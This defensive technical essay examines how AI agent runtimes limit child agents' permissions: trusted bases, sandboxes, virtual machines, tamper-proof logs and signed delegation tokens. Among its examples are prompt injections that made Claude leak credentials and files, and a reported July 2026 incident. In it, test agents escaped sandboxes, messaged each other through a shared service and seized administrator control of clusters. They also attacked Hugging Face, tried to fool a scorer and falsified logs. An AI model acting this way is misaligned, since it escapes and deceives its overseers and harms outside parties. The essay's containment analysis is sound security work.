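The code that decides includes the spawn check, the check on each action, and any code that prepares requests for them, such as the code that works out which file a path refers to. Suppose `docs` contains a symbolic link to a folder outside the project where the developer keeps cloud passwords. If the runtime checks the path before following the link, it sees a path inside `docs` and approves the request. The summarising child can then read a file that even the coding agent's grant doesn't cover. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 account of the company's sandboxes, warns that a program has to resolve links before it validates the path.

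The data behind the decision, including the grants, the record of each agent's parent, and the policy rules, matters as much as the code. If an error in this data ties the summarising child's conversation to the coding agent's name, the summarising child can obtain a child of its own with internet access, even though the comparison worked correctly.

Policy can also come from a source nobody has approved. Claude Code used to read a project's settings file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. A stranger could put a hook in that file, and its command would run as soon as a developer started Claude Code there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic fixed each one by making Claude Code wait to read project settings until the user agrees to trust the folder.

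The check also has to trust the code that carries out approved requests. Say the developer has limited both the coding agent and the version checker to the library's website. The check approves an address on that site, the site redirects the request elsewhere, and the fetching code follows the redirect without a second check. The child has then contacted a server that neither it nor its parent is allowed to contact. Local MCP servers are a bigger risk. *Agent libOS* acknowledges that such a server runs as native code under the host account, so a tool for looking up one customer could do anything that account can.

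All of this code runs on a language runtime such as Python, the operating system's kernel, the firmware that starts the machine, and the processor. A kernel bug could let a program started by `npm test` ignore its Landlock rules and change files outside the project, which the coding agent's own grant doesn't allow.

The trusted base also includes people, because a developer can mistakenly give the version checker a permission that the coding agent lacks, and the runtime would enforce the mistake. Approving requests one at a time isn't a strong safeguard either. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how many approvals were wrong, but Anthropic also says that users pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows.

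A user can also pass on an attack without knowing it. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. A check on the user's intentions would have found nothing unusual, because the instruction came from the user. Limits on file access and network connections would have stopped the attack.

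### Two published lists

Few products come with a full list of what they depend on. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, complains that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust those products. Eisenach and colleagues give such a list for their runtime, as does *Agent libOS*.

| Part of the base | L3M | Agent libOS |
|---|---|---|
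| Code that decides | Lean's proof checker and compiler | The runtime's managers, the code that assembles them, and add-on modules the operator has accepted |
| Data behind the decision | The ledger of agents and grants, the settings, a fixed set of certificate authorities | The storage system and the registered policies |
| Code that carries out effects | Six small C files; the programs `git`, `tmux`, `unshare` and `timeout`; the model provider's API | The components that connect to files, shells, Git and remote services |
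| Everything beneath | The Linux kernel | The Python interpreter and the host's operating system |
| People | The human who writes the first grant and answers review requests | Issuers of permissions, anyone who approves a request, and any administrator with direct access to the database |

Faults in some of the small entries could be serious. L3M uses `unshare` to run commands without a network, so a fault in it could give an offline child internet access. Certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites. If one issued a false certificate, a stranger's server could pass for the payment library's.

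The length of a list is a poor measure of how much a runtime depends on. L3M's list has an entry for each C file but only one for the whole Linux kernel, which is tens of millions of lines long. Neither list includes firmware or the processor. The L3M list also omits most of L3M's own Lean code, presumably because theorems cover the central checks. Any Lean code the theorems don't cover is still part of the trusted base, and Eisenach and colleagues do say in their conclusion that L3M trusts the runtime rather than the model.

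Agent libOS lists the administrator as trusted because anyone with direct database access can alter its records, including those that would show the change. L3M's list omits the administrator, but Eisenach and colleagues exclude "writers outside L3M" from their design's scope, and that includes an administrator who edits the ledger by hand.

The trusted base can also grow after installation. Agent libOS loads add-on modules as trusted Python code, and its optional desktop interface adds the Electron toolkit and its third-party dependencies. In L3M, only a review of each command stops an agent with an unsandboxed shell from changing its own grant, and the user can turn that review off. Doing so in effect adds the model to the trusted base, although L3M's design treats the model as hostile everywhere else.

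### Trusted does not mean trustworthy

Agent libOS lists the administrator as trusted because it has no defence against a dishonest one. The listing doesn't show that the administrator is trustworthy, since a component is trustworthy only if there's good reason to think it won't fail.

Evidence that a component is trustworthy can come from tests, from years of use under attack, or from proofs. *Agent libOS* relies mainly on tests, and matches 149 invariants to a suite of 8,903 tests. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include, but L3M's theorem about restricting a role by a parent's grant covers every possible pair of grants, so no combination of folders and servers can break it. A proof about a mathematical model, rather than L3M's own code, could still miss a mistake made when turning the model into code.

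But L3M's theorems concern individual checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks together make the runtime safe, but acknowledge that they haven't proved it. To see the gap, suppose the summarising child opens `docs/migration.md`. In L3M, any code that opens a file must present a token, a value that records which folders the agent may use.

| What has to be true | Basis for believing it |
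|---|---|
| The text of the path doesn't lead out of the child's folders | Theorem |
| No link on the disk leads out of them either | The file-opening code checks when the child uses the path |
| L3M creates a token only for access that the grant includes | Theorem |
| No other code can create or forge a token | An automatic inspection of the code in every build |
| The operating system opens the file that L3M asked for | Trust in Linux |

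If any of these is false, the child may open a file it shouldn't, even though both theorems are correct. The automatic inspection is a strong precaution because it examines the code after Lean has worked out what each name refers to, so a programmer can't hide a forbidden call behind another name. However, the inspection program could have bugs of its own.

When a theorem depends on outside software, L3M can include that dependence in the theorem as an assumption. For example, the theorem that a user can undo an agent's edit assumes that Git returns the bytes it stored. L3M also records what observation would disprove the assumption. Other gaps aren't covered by any theorem. For example, agents can write Lean programs to use as tools, and there is no proof that a malicious program couldn't affect the host while L3M loads it.

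A proof also depends on whoever decides what to prove. L3M won't build if a code change breaks a theorem, but it may build if the change also weakens the theorem to fit the code. Eisenach and colleagues raise this problem for agents that work on L3M's own source. They want a person or a different agent to hold the specification and judge each change against it. The check then has to trust that reviewer too.

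### How far seL4's proofs go

seL4 is a microkernel, a deliberately small operating-system kernel that leaves most services to ordinary programs. Its developers have proved that the C code in the verified configurations does exactly what the specification describes. For some configurations, seL4's developers have extended the proof to the machine code, so a compiler bug can't undermine it. They have also proved for some configurations that a program can't change another program's data, interfere with its access to resources or learn its information without authorisation.

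These proofs cover about 10,000 lines of code, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what they leave to trust:

- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code, on ARM processors, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel and leave it in a proper initial state.
- The hardware works as the developers' model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.
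- The developers have found all the conditions under which the kernel's own use of memory is safe. The proof software can't confirm that this list is complete.

The proof of confidentiality has a further limit, since it doesn't cover leaks through timing.

Such a list lets somebody who accepts the proofs concentrate on a few small pieces, and the kernel's history suggests that these are the right pieces to worry about. By the project's own account, its developers have found no functional defects in the verified code since they finished the main proof in 2009. Over the same period they found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers.

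Eisenach and colleagues don't try to prove one theorem about the whole of L3M, and L3M runs on Linux, which has no proof like seL4's. Moving an agent runtime to seL4 would give it a much more trustworthy kernel, but the ceiling would still depend on the runtime. seL4's proofs hold only if the system is set up correctly. For instance, two programs that should be separate mustn't have write access to each other. Like Linux, seL4 can't check token budgets or email recipients. If the runtime gave a child too much access, seL4 would let the child use it.

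### Making the base smaller

A designer can put the permission check in a small separate program, so that the code for prompts, conversations and the screen can't change its decisions. The program has to run as its own process, because a bug in code that shares a process with the check can usually alter the check's memory. A separate user account is better still, because processes under the same account can usually edit each other's files, and Li and colleagues found that they could read each other's environment variables. If the agent's commands run under an account that can't write to the runtime's code or grants, the kernel blocks them from changing either, so the designer must still trust the kernel.

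Another option is to give agents fewer kinds of operation. An L3M agent without a shell uses only tools whose effects L3M can undo or has limited in advance, so nobody has to review its actions. Eisenach and colleagues measured how removing the shell affects performance on 37 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three attempts at each. Using Claude Opus 5, L3M solved 41.7% of the tasks at least once with a shell and 27.0% without. Claude Code solved 59.5% with the same model and all its permission checks off. The sample is small and nobody had tuned L3M for the benchmark, but losing about a third of the solved tasks is a lot to give up for a smaller trusted base.

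A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own kernel, lets an agent keep its shell. A program on the host, called a hypervisor, runs the virtual machine and controls which devices and which parts of the host's memory it can use. A command that exploits a bug in the virtual machine's kernel gains control of that machine only. To reach the host, it must exploit another flaw, in the hypervisor or in something the two machines share. The outer limits on the command therefore depend on the hypervisor and the host, not on the kernel the command runs on.

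The runtime should keep both the check and its grants outside the virtual machine, because a command that takes over the machine's kernel can change grants stored inside. A virtual machine also sets one outer limit for everything in it, so the hypervisor can't give the coding agent and the version checker different access if they run their commands in the same machine. For the hypervisor to enforce the ceiling between parent and child, the runtime would have to start a second machine for the child and share fewer folders with it.

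### Anthropic's choices for three products

Anthropic isolates agents differently in each of three products, depending on what the agent needs and what the user can judge. In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, where files last only for the session. The container uses gVisor, which handles programs' system calls itself so that fewer reach the host's kernel. The agent cannot access files on the user's computer, so the main concern is protecting Anthropic's servers and keeping customers apart.

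Claude Code has to work with the developer's own files and tools. At first it asked for approval before every write, shell command and network connection, because developers can usually tell what a command will do. Users soon tired of the prompts. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox that allows writes within the project and blocks network access by default, and the number of prompts fell by 84%.

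The sandbox leaves much of Claude Code in the trusted base. A process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, so a persuasive planted instruction or a careless click can get a command run without it. The sandbox also covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks still run directly on the host unless the user puts all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

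Claude Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic didn't think its users should have to judge shell commands. It wanted a fixed limit that didn't depend on approval, so it chose a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The machine can access the folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder, but passwords stay on the host. In the original design, the agent loop, which passes requests between the model and the tools, also ran inside the machine, so no outside process could exempt a command from the limits.

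Anthropic later moved the loop to the host, because the whole product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. It says the move had minimal effect on security, since the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. That is convincing for shell commands but less so for other tools. In local sessions of Cowork, according to Anthropic's support pages, the loop's file access, web fetches and local MCP plugins also run on the host, under a permission system in the application. (On the Pro and Max plans, local sessions now cover only tasks that users started on the device before 6 October 2026.) For those operations, the check must also trust the application's permission code. But a command that takes over the virtual machine can no longer alter the loop without also escaping to the host. If a runtime kept its child agents' grants with the loop, they would have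 the same protection.

Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor the agent inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

The virtual machine also didn't prevent a leak through Anthropic's own service. Its proxy allowed traffic to that service because Cowork can't work without it. Someone outside the company demonstrated the leak with a malicious file in the user's folder, which contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on its list. Anthropic fixed this by adding another proxy, inside the virtual machine, that rejects requests to the service unless they carry that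 machine's own session token.

Anthropic's general lesson from its incidents is that hypervisors, system-call filters and other widely used components held up, while the flaws were in the code it wrote around them. This is one company's experience, but the lesson is plausible, since attackers and researchers have spent years testing the common components. An agent runtime can use an established hypervisor to confine commands, but the code that compares a child's grant with its parent's is usually new, and far fewer people have tried to break it.

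## Why can an attacker who controls the host switch the check off?

An attacker who can write to the runtime's code or data doesn't need a bug in the comparison code to get past the ceiling, because the host will run the altered runtime just as it would the original.

Suppose the summarising child asks to read the shop's settings file. Write i for the identity the runtime assigns to the caller, r for the request, G for the stored grants, C for the checking code and E for the code that acts on the answer. Then

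outcome = E(C(G(i), r), r).

The runtime looks up the caller's grant, checks the request against it and passes the result to the file tool, which opens the file or returns an error. An attacker who controls the host can change the outcome in four places.

| Part | Change | What remains intact |
|---|---|---|
| Checking code, C | The comparison always answers "permit" | The grants, the identity and the file tool |
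| Stored grants, G | The child's entry now includes the settings file | All of the code |
| Caller's identity, i | The request now appears to come from the coding agent | All of the grants and the comparison |
| Code that acts on the answer, E | The file tool opens the file whatever the answer | The check, which still refuses |

Any one of these changes is enough, so a defender who protects three of the four parts has gained very little.

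Proofs don't help against this attacker. L3M's theorem about spawning compares a child's grant only with the one its parent has on record. If the attacker forges that record, L3M correctly admits any child whose request falls within the forged grant. The theorem still holds, but the child can end up with authority that no human gave to any agent in the tree. If the attacker replaces the checking code instead, the theorem still holds for the original program, but that program is no longer running.

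### Tests on the same host

The runtime could test itself. When it starts, it could compare a fingerprint of its own code with a recorded one. Once a minute, it could also send itself a request that should fail, and shut down if the request succeeds. These tests are worth having because they catch accidents and careless intruders.

But a self-test is also code and data on the host. The attacker can replace the recorded fingerprint, delete the test, or alter the check so that it refuses the test request and permits everything else. A second program could monitor the first, but the attacker can change that one too, and adding more monitors on the host still leaves the last one unmonitored.

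An attacker who controls the kernel may be able to bypass the watchers without tampering with them. Programs read files through the kernel, so an altered kernel can return the original code to a watcher while running different code.

The last monitor in the chain has to be something the attacker can't write to. It could be a separate machine, a hypervisor beneath the kernel, or a part of the processor that signs a statement of what software the machine loaded (attestation). Which of these is enough depends on how much of the host the attacker controls.

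### Levels of host control

In the table, the attacker controls the named part but nothing beneath it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor-protected area meant to keep code and data safe from the operating system.

| The attacker controls | What the attacker can change | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The runtime's user account | Files that account may write, often including the runtime's code and grants | Checks and grants under another account; the kernel's own rules |
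| The administrator account | Every account, file and program on that system, and usually the kernel as well | A hypervisor's limits, if the system is a virtual machine; checks on other machines |
| The kernel | Everything the system's programs read or do, including the results of Landlock and seccomp checks | A hypervisor's limits; memory inside a TEE, if it works as designed; checks on other machines |
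| The hypervisor | The memory, disks and network traffic of its virtual machines | Memory inside a TEE, if it works as designed; checks on other machines |
| The physical computer | Its disks, attached devices and start-up settings | Checks on other machines; an encrypted disk, while the computer is off and the key is elsewhere |

A higher level doesn't always let an attacker do more. For example, a thief with a locked, encrypted laptop has physical control of it but may be able to do less than someone with the developer's password.

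For a coding agent on a laptop, the user account matters most, because the agent's commands usually run under the same account as everything else the developer does. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes a default profile that lets commands change the project but keeps the folder with Codex's own configuration read-only, so a command can't loosen the sandbox by editing its settings. OpenAI acknowledges that a command could still do harm, for instance by altering a code-formatting package inside the project that the developer's editor might later run outside the sandbox. Whoever wrote the alteration would then have access to the developer's account.

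Whether an attacker inside a sandbox can reach the check through the kernel depends largely on the kind of sandbox. Containers share the host's kernel, as Willison notes in recommending Luis Cardoso's guide to sandboxes. So an attacker who takes over the kernel from inside a container also controls the runtime's check, if the runtime is on that host. A virtual machine prevents this because it has a separate kernel. NVIDIA recommends using a virtual machine, though not as a mandatory control.

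### L3M's "wild" grant

An L3M agent can reach its own grant through an unsandboxed shell, which comes from an axis called `wild` that is off by default. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that with `wild` on, a single shell command can also reach the ledger, and they call the review of that command "the only wall". The command can rewrite old entries because it doesn't have to go through L3M's own code.

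By default, another model, which has no tools, reviews the command and the agent's stated reason for it. If the reviewer judges the command safe and the agent still wants to run it, L3M runs it without asking a human. If the reviewer objects and the agent insists, they argue for one more round, and a human decides only if they still disagree. L3M treats an unclear verdict, or a reviewer it can't reach, as an objection.

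Those defaults are careful, but the agent writes the reason, so a hijacked agent can write a misleading one. An operator can also set L3M to approve unresolved disagreements automatically when nobody is present. Eisenach and colleagues describe review as an extra defence rather than a boundary, and they exclude the unsandboxed shell from their argument that L3M confines its agents.

If the command gets through, L3M checks the agent's next spawn request against the forged ledger. At first, the forgery adds little on that host, because the agent could already do most things there through its shell. But if the developer notices something odd and revokes `wild`, any children the agent spawned in the meantime still have grants that look properly issued.

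### Three routes to host control

An outsider needs a stolen password or a software flaw to get into the host. The people who run the host want to keep the outsider out, so ordinary security work helps. They can install updates, keep the check under a separate account and rebuild the machine after a break-in.

A dishonest operator can get around the check without breaking into the host. Suppose the web shop pays another company to run its agents, and the company promises that no child can read customers' orders. One of the company's administrators can add that permission, let a child read the orders and then remove the permission. The shop can ask for the list of grants, the logs and a demonstration in which a child fails to read an order, but all three would come from the host that the shop has reason to doubt. Stronger access controls on the host wouldn't help either, since the administrator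 would have the credentials to get past them.

An agent starts inside the runtime with a grant, and that grant partly determines how hard it is for the agent to take control of the host. The summarising child has no shell, so it can't run a program that attacks the kernel. An agent with an unsandboxed shell may need only one command to reach the grants. A tight ceiling therefore helps protect the host it depends on. But the loosest grant on the machine limits this protection, because an agent that gains control of the host can remove the limits on all the others.

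### Which boundaries failed in the Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of agents gaining control of machines they were meant to be confined on happened in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a service that many of them shared.

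In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes failures at several levels:

- The shared package service failed to keep agents apart. They used it to exchange messages, and flaws in the service also gave them a way to the internet.
- On 9 July, two agents separately gained administrator control of the virtual machines that held their sandboxes.
- OpenAI's network controls refused a direct attempt by one of those agents to reach the internet. The agent then got out through the package service.
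- On 19 July, agents escaped from a container that ran the package service and became administrators of the machine beneath it. They went on to gain administrator control of a whole cluster, a group of machines that one system manages together, and reached credentials for OpenAI's store of secrets.

The events of 19 July came after the attack on Hugging Face. In that attack, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrative access on several clusters in less than 13 hours.

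METR, an organisation that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

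The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, though they describe those agents as often unreliable. They didn't examine the later takeover of OpenAI's own machines or try to confirm OpenAI's report, so the account of it rests on OpenAI and the advisers it hired, including the security company CrowdStrike. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the university's newspaper that the companies' accounts of such incidents were plausible but that outsiders couldn't fully verify them (Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026)).

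An agent with administrator control of a runtime's host could make any of the four changes in the first table. The agents in the incident gained that level of control over machines that OpenAI had built to hold them. The incident didn't test a capability ceiling, though. The agents were separate runs, not parents and children, and neither investigation describes an agent rewriting a parent's or child's grant.

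### Would the logs reveal tampering?

A developer might still rely on logs, because the runtime's log should show when an attacker changes a grant, and the developer can then repair the damage.

A log on the same host has the same weakness as the grants. The attacker can edit it or stop the runtime from writing an entry. Linking each entry to the previous one by a fingerprint makes a single edit obvious, but an attacker who can rewrite the whole file can recompute all the fingerprints.

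It is much better to send each log entry to another machine as soon as the runtime writes it. An attacker who takes over the host at noon can't change the entries sent by 11:59, which may include signs of the break-in. From noon on, however, the other machine receives only what the attacker chooses to send.

OpenAI reports that its models sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs, but that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found successful, small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An agent appeared to run one command while a different one ran in its place. The two findings are compatible if the log correctly recorded what the model requested (r in the formula) but something else happened in the sandbox. Such a log would be an inaccurate record of what the agent did although nobody had edited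 it, so it would not be reliable evidence about E.

Even an accurate log helps only if someone acts on it in time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents in a hacking test that were misusing the package service. They decided there was no need to stop the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

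OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, and an alert in June had already failed to stop the agents. Logs on another machine are valuable for investigating an attack and deciding what to rebuild, but they don't keep the child within its grant during the attack.

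### Does an attacker with the host still need the child?

Another objection is that someone who controls the developer's laptop can read the settings file directly, so it makes no difference whether the summarising child can read it too.

This is correct for files on that laptop. A ceiling isn't meant to protect the host's data from the host's administrator, and a designer shouldn't spend much effort trying to make it do so.

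The objection is weaker when the runtime controls access to something the attacker can't otherwise reach. A company might run its permission check on one server and its agents' tools on twenty others. An attacker who controls only the first server can't open files on the other twenty directly, but can forge a grant on the first server and have a child agent open them.

An attacker may also want to use the child, because a model can read thousands of documents and write programs. A dishonest operator can give it those tasks under somebody else's name. If the log records that a child with a valid grant read the customers' orders, suspicion falls on the agent or on whoever wrote its task. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument that least privilege leaves fewer suspects depends on the grants being genuine.

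The objection also doesn't help anyone who relied on the ceiling as a promise. The shop that paid another company to run its agents wanted to know that no child agent would read its customers' orders. Learning that the administrator could have read them directly doesn't give the shop that assurance.

### Do agents rarely get that far?

By July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments, so this is not a remote possibility. Mickens says that some people were still dismissing his group's work on sandbox escapes as a defence against science fiction in 2025.

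In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) mostly assesses other people's arguments. He suggests that the known incidents may be only a small part of what has happened, since outside investigators keep finding more traces of the agents' activity on public websites. He also notes that escapes have continued. In September, OpenAI paused training runs after an agent found a way to contact a chatbot outside its sandbox.

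Putting each agent in its own sandbox gives little protection against instructions passed through a service that all the agents can write to. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green observes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in the package service, and that those instructions changed what the recipients did. He argues that if personal agents can pass such instructions through email or shared documents, they have the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine. Researchers have shown that models will pass on self-copying instructions, but Green knows of no case outside a test.

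Others blame the way OpenAI built its sandbox. The head of Coder argues in TechRadar that the escape is a distraction, because poorly built sandboxes are easy to leave and a properly configured one would have changed the outcome. Alderson, in *AI safety vs security*, finds it hard to see why anyone expected two of the network rules involved to contain highly capable agents. Neither was replying to Green. OpenAI's report partly supports this view, since it lists shared credentials and a publicly known kernel flaw among the things the agents used.

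But "properly configured" has to mean more than adding an ordinary virtual machine. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who tried to contain OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber in a virtual machine and concluded that an off-the-shelf one isn't enough for an agent with strong hacking skills. This one test doesn't show how well a carefully stripped-down virtual machine would do. The ceiling fails whether the agent escapes through its own skill or through a poorly configured sandbox, because it can then rewrite the grants.

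The objection is right that most agents don't get nearly this far. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 1,200 that exchanged messages were at most about 6% of them, and far fewer are known to have gained control of a machine. The conditions were also unusual. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product.

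A low rate per agent doesn't give much comfort when there are many agents. Suppose one run in 10,000 ends in host control, and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one such run among 20,000 is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

If the rate is a hundred times lower, the chance falls to about 2%, but for an operator with two million runs it rises back to 86%. These rates are invented, and real runs may not be independent. In July, agents told each other what they had found, so one agent's success made the next more likely. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity, calls the attack a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

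A company with thousands of agents that have shells and share services should design for the possibility that an agent takes control of the host. This is probably less of a worry than a bad summary for a developer who has one coding agent, tight limits and no secrets worth stealing.

### What host control doesn't give

An attacker who controls the host can forge any answer the runtime gives, but not a decision that another system makes for itself. Suppose the coding agent's cloud account is allowed to read the shop's database but not delete it. The attacker can write "delete" into the agent's grant, and the runtime will then pass on a delete request, but the cloud provider will refuse it.

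L3M works this way with AWS, Amazon's cloud service. A human configures which AWS accounts L3M may use, and AWS controls which roles (sets of permissions) each account can take on. A forged L3M grant could let a child use one of those accounts, but not take on a role that AWS denies to that account.

An attacker can also erase the coding agent's two-million-token limit from the runtime's records, but if the developer has set a spending cap with the model provider, the provider will still stop at the cap. Without that cap, the only limit is the provider's bill, as Eisenach and colleagues say of an L3M session with no budget.

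Outside checks refused some requests in July. One agent obtained temporary credentials for a Hugging Face machine that let it read the machine's details, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Other agents had credentials with more authority and read secrets. A remote check limits an attacker to what the stolen credentials allow, so it's a poor substitute for the ceiling if those credentials are broad. The host often holds credentials for everything its agents might need, so a child that could use only a small part of that authority through the runtime can use all of it once the runtime's check is gone.

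The remote system must also check whose records the agent may change. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes a gym's booking agent whose authority specified which part of the booking system it could call but not whose reservation it could change. Anyone who took over that agent's host could change every member's reservation, and the booking system would accept each request as valid.

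OpenAI now limits high-risk agents' network access at both the sandbox and the surrounding cluster, and is adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. An agent that takes over its sandbox can rewrite the sandbox's limit, but the cluster's limit should still block the connection unless the agent also takes over the cluster, as agents did on 19 July.

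## Can signed tokens protect the ceiling when the host is not trusted?

An outside service can still refuse requests from a compromised host, but it usually judges them by the host's credentials, which are often much broader than any one child's grant. With signed tokens, each request carries a record of the child's own limits, and the service that receives the request checks that record itself. (A token here is a signed permission, unrelated to the tokens that measure a model's text.)

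Suppose the web shop keeps its packages in a private registry, a server that another company runs. The coding agent may read and publish packages there, while the version checker only needs to read them. If both agents use the same password, the registry can't distinguish them, and whoever takes over the runtime can make the version checker publish a package. If the version checker's only credential is a read-only token, the registry rejects any publish request from it, even one the runtime has approved.

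The version checker must not be able to loosen the limits in its own token. Ideally, the coding agent can also make the token without asking the registry every time it spawns a child.

### Macaroons

In 2014, Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons, tokens that use a keyed hash to meet both requirements. A keyed hash H(k, m) turns a key k and a message m into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly compute the fingerprint without the key or recover the key from the fingerprint.

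The registry has a secret key K. It starts a macaroon for the coding agent by hashing a name for the grant:

T₀ = H(K, "shop grant 17").

The coding agent receives the name and the fingerprint T₀, called a tag. When it spawns the version checker, it adds a restriction and uses its own tag as the key:

T₁ = H(T₀, "read only").

It gives the version checker the name, the restriction and T₁, but keeps T₀ to itself. Now suppose the version checker spawns a helper to look at a single package:

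T₂ = H(T₁, "package payments only").

The helper sends the registry the name, both restrictions and T₂. The registry starts from K, repeats the three hashes and compares its result with T₂. If they match, it checks that the request obeys both restrictions.

| What the helper tries | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Remove "package payments only" | The helper would need T₁, and it can't work back to T₁ from T₂ |
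| Remove "read only" | The helper would need a new tag made with T₀, which it never received |
| Change "read only" to "read and publish" | This also needs T₀ |
| Add "may publish" | The helper can add it, but the registry still enforces "read only" |

Because of the last row, nobody has to compare the child's grant with the parent's. The registry applies every restriction in the list, so adding one can only reduce what the macaroon allows, just as another Landlock layer can only reduce what a process may open. A request has to satisfy both file patterns, so it doesn't matter whether one covers the other.

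The drawback is that the registry needs K to check a macaroon, and K also lets it make one. Every service that checks macaroons this way holds the minting key, according to *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. If the registry, the cloud provider and a payment company all accepted the shop's macaroons, each could make one that the other two would accept. A central service could check macaroons for all three, but then they would depend on it for every request.

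A basic macaroon also works for anyone who copies it. If the version checker's macaroon ends up in a log, anyone who reads the log can use it.

### Tokens that any service can check

Digital signatures avoid the shared key. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a token format for agents based on such signatures. The first version dates from March 2026, and the latest one found is from 15 June. It is still an individual proposal, not an IETF standard, and the June version expires on 17 December unless replaced.

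A chain begins with a root issuer, which could be a company's existing login server. The root issuer signs a token for the coding agent, and the coding agent signs a narrower one for the version checker.

| | Coding agent's token | Version checker's token |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Root issuer | Coding agent |
| Public key in the token | Coding agent's | Version checker's |
| Tools | Read package, publish package | Read package |
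| Packages | `payments`, `basket` | `payments` |
| Expiry | 13:00 | 12:30 |
| Further delegations allowed | 2 | 0 |
| Link to parent | None | Fingerprint of the coding agent's token |

The coding agent makes the second token offline. Under the existing web standard for token exchange, an agent has to contact the login server at each delegation, so a long chain of agents stops whenever that server is down.

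To read a package, the version checker sends the registry both tokens and a new signed statement of the tool, the exact arguments, the time and the token it is using. This statement, called a proof of possession, shows that the sender holds the private key that matches the public key in the last token. Agents' tokens pass through model inputs, tool results and messages, where other programs may see them, but a program that copies a token can't sign the statement.

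The registry then makes five checks and refuses the request if any of them fails.

1. The root issuer signed the first token.
2. Each later token has a valid signature from the agent that holds the one before it, and includes that token's fingerprint.
3. Each later token allows no more than the one before it in tools, arguments, lifetime and number of delegations.
4. The request is within the last token's limits.
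5. The proof of possession is recent, matches the request and has a signature from the last token's holder.

The registry needs only the root issuer's public key for this, which cannot be used to make tokens. The fingerprint in the second check matters when an agent has tokens for several jobs. Without it, somebody could take the version checker's token from the upgrade job and present it under a token the coding agent holds for another job.

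The third check compares grants, so the difficulty with patterns comes back. Niyikiza gave an example in March, when tokens could contain conditions written in a small programming language. Suppose a parent may approve amounts below 10,000, and its child's token has this condition:

(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000

Here `||` means "or", so the child may approve anything below 1,000,000. A careless comparison would accept the text because it begins with the parent's condition. The March version prevented this with strict rules about brackets. The June version removes the language this condition uses from the core format, along with regular expressions and file patterns, and leaves simpler conditions such as exact values, numeric ranges and lists. People can still propose richer conditions as extensions, but they must supply a reliable method for comparing them.

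### What does the signature guarantee?

The coding agent's private key can sign anything, including a token that lets the version checker delete every package. That token's signature would be valid, and the registry would reject it only because the third check compares it with the coding agent's own token, which doesn't allow deleting packages.

Signatures show who issued each token and that nobody has changed it since. A service must also compare the child's grant with its parent's limits to keep the child within them. Macaroons differ because their chained hashes leave no way to express a wider grant. In March, Niyikiza listed "cryptographically enforced attenuation" as a design goal. The June version changes this to "verifiable attenuation", which is a better description because a service has to do the verifying. Niyikiza also warns that a service that skips the comparison does nothing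 to contain a compromised agent, and reports that formal verification of the comparison rules is still in progress.

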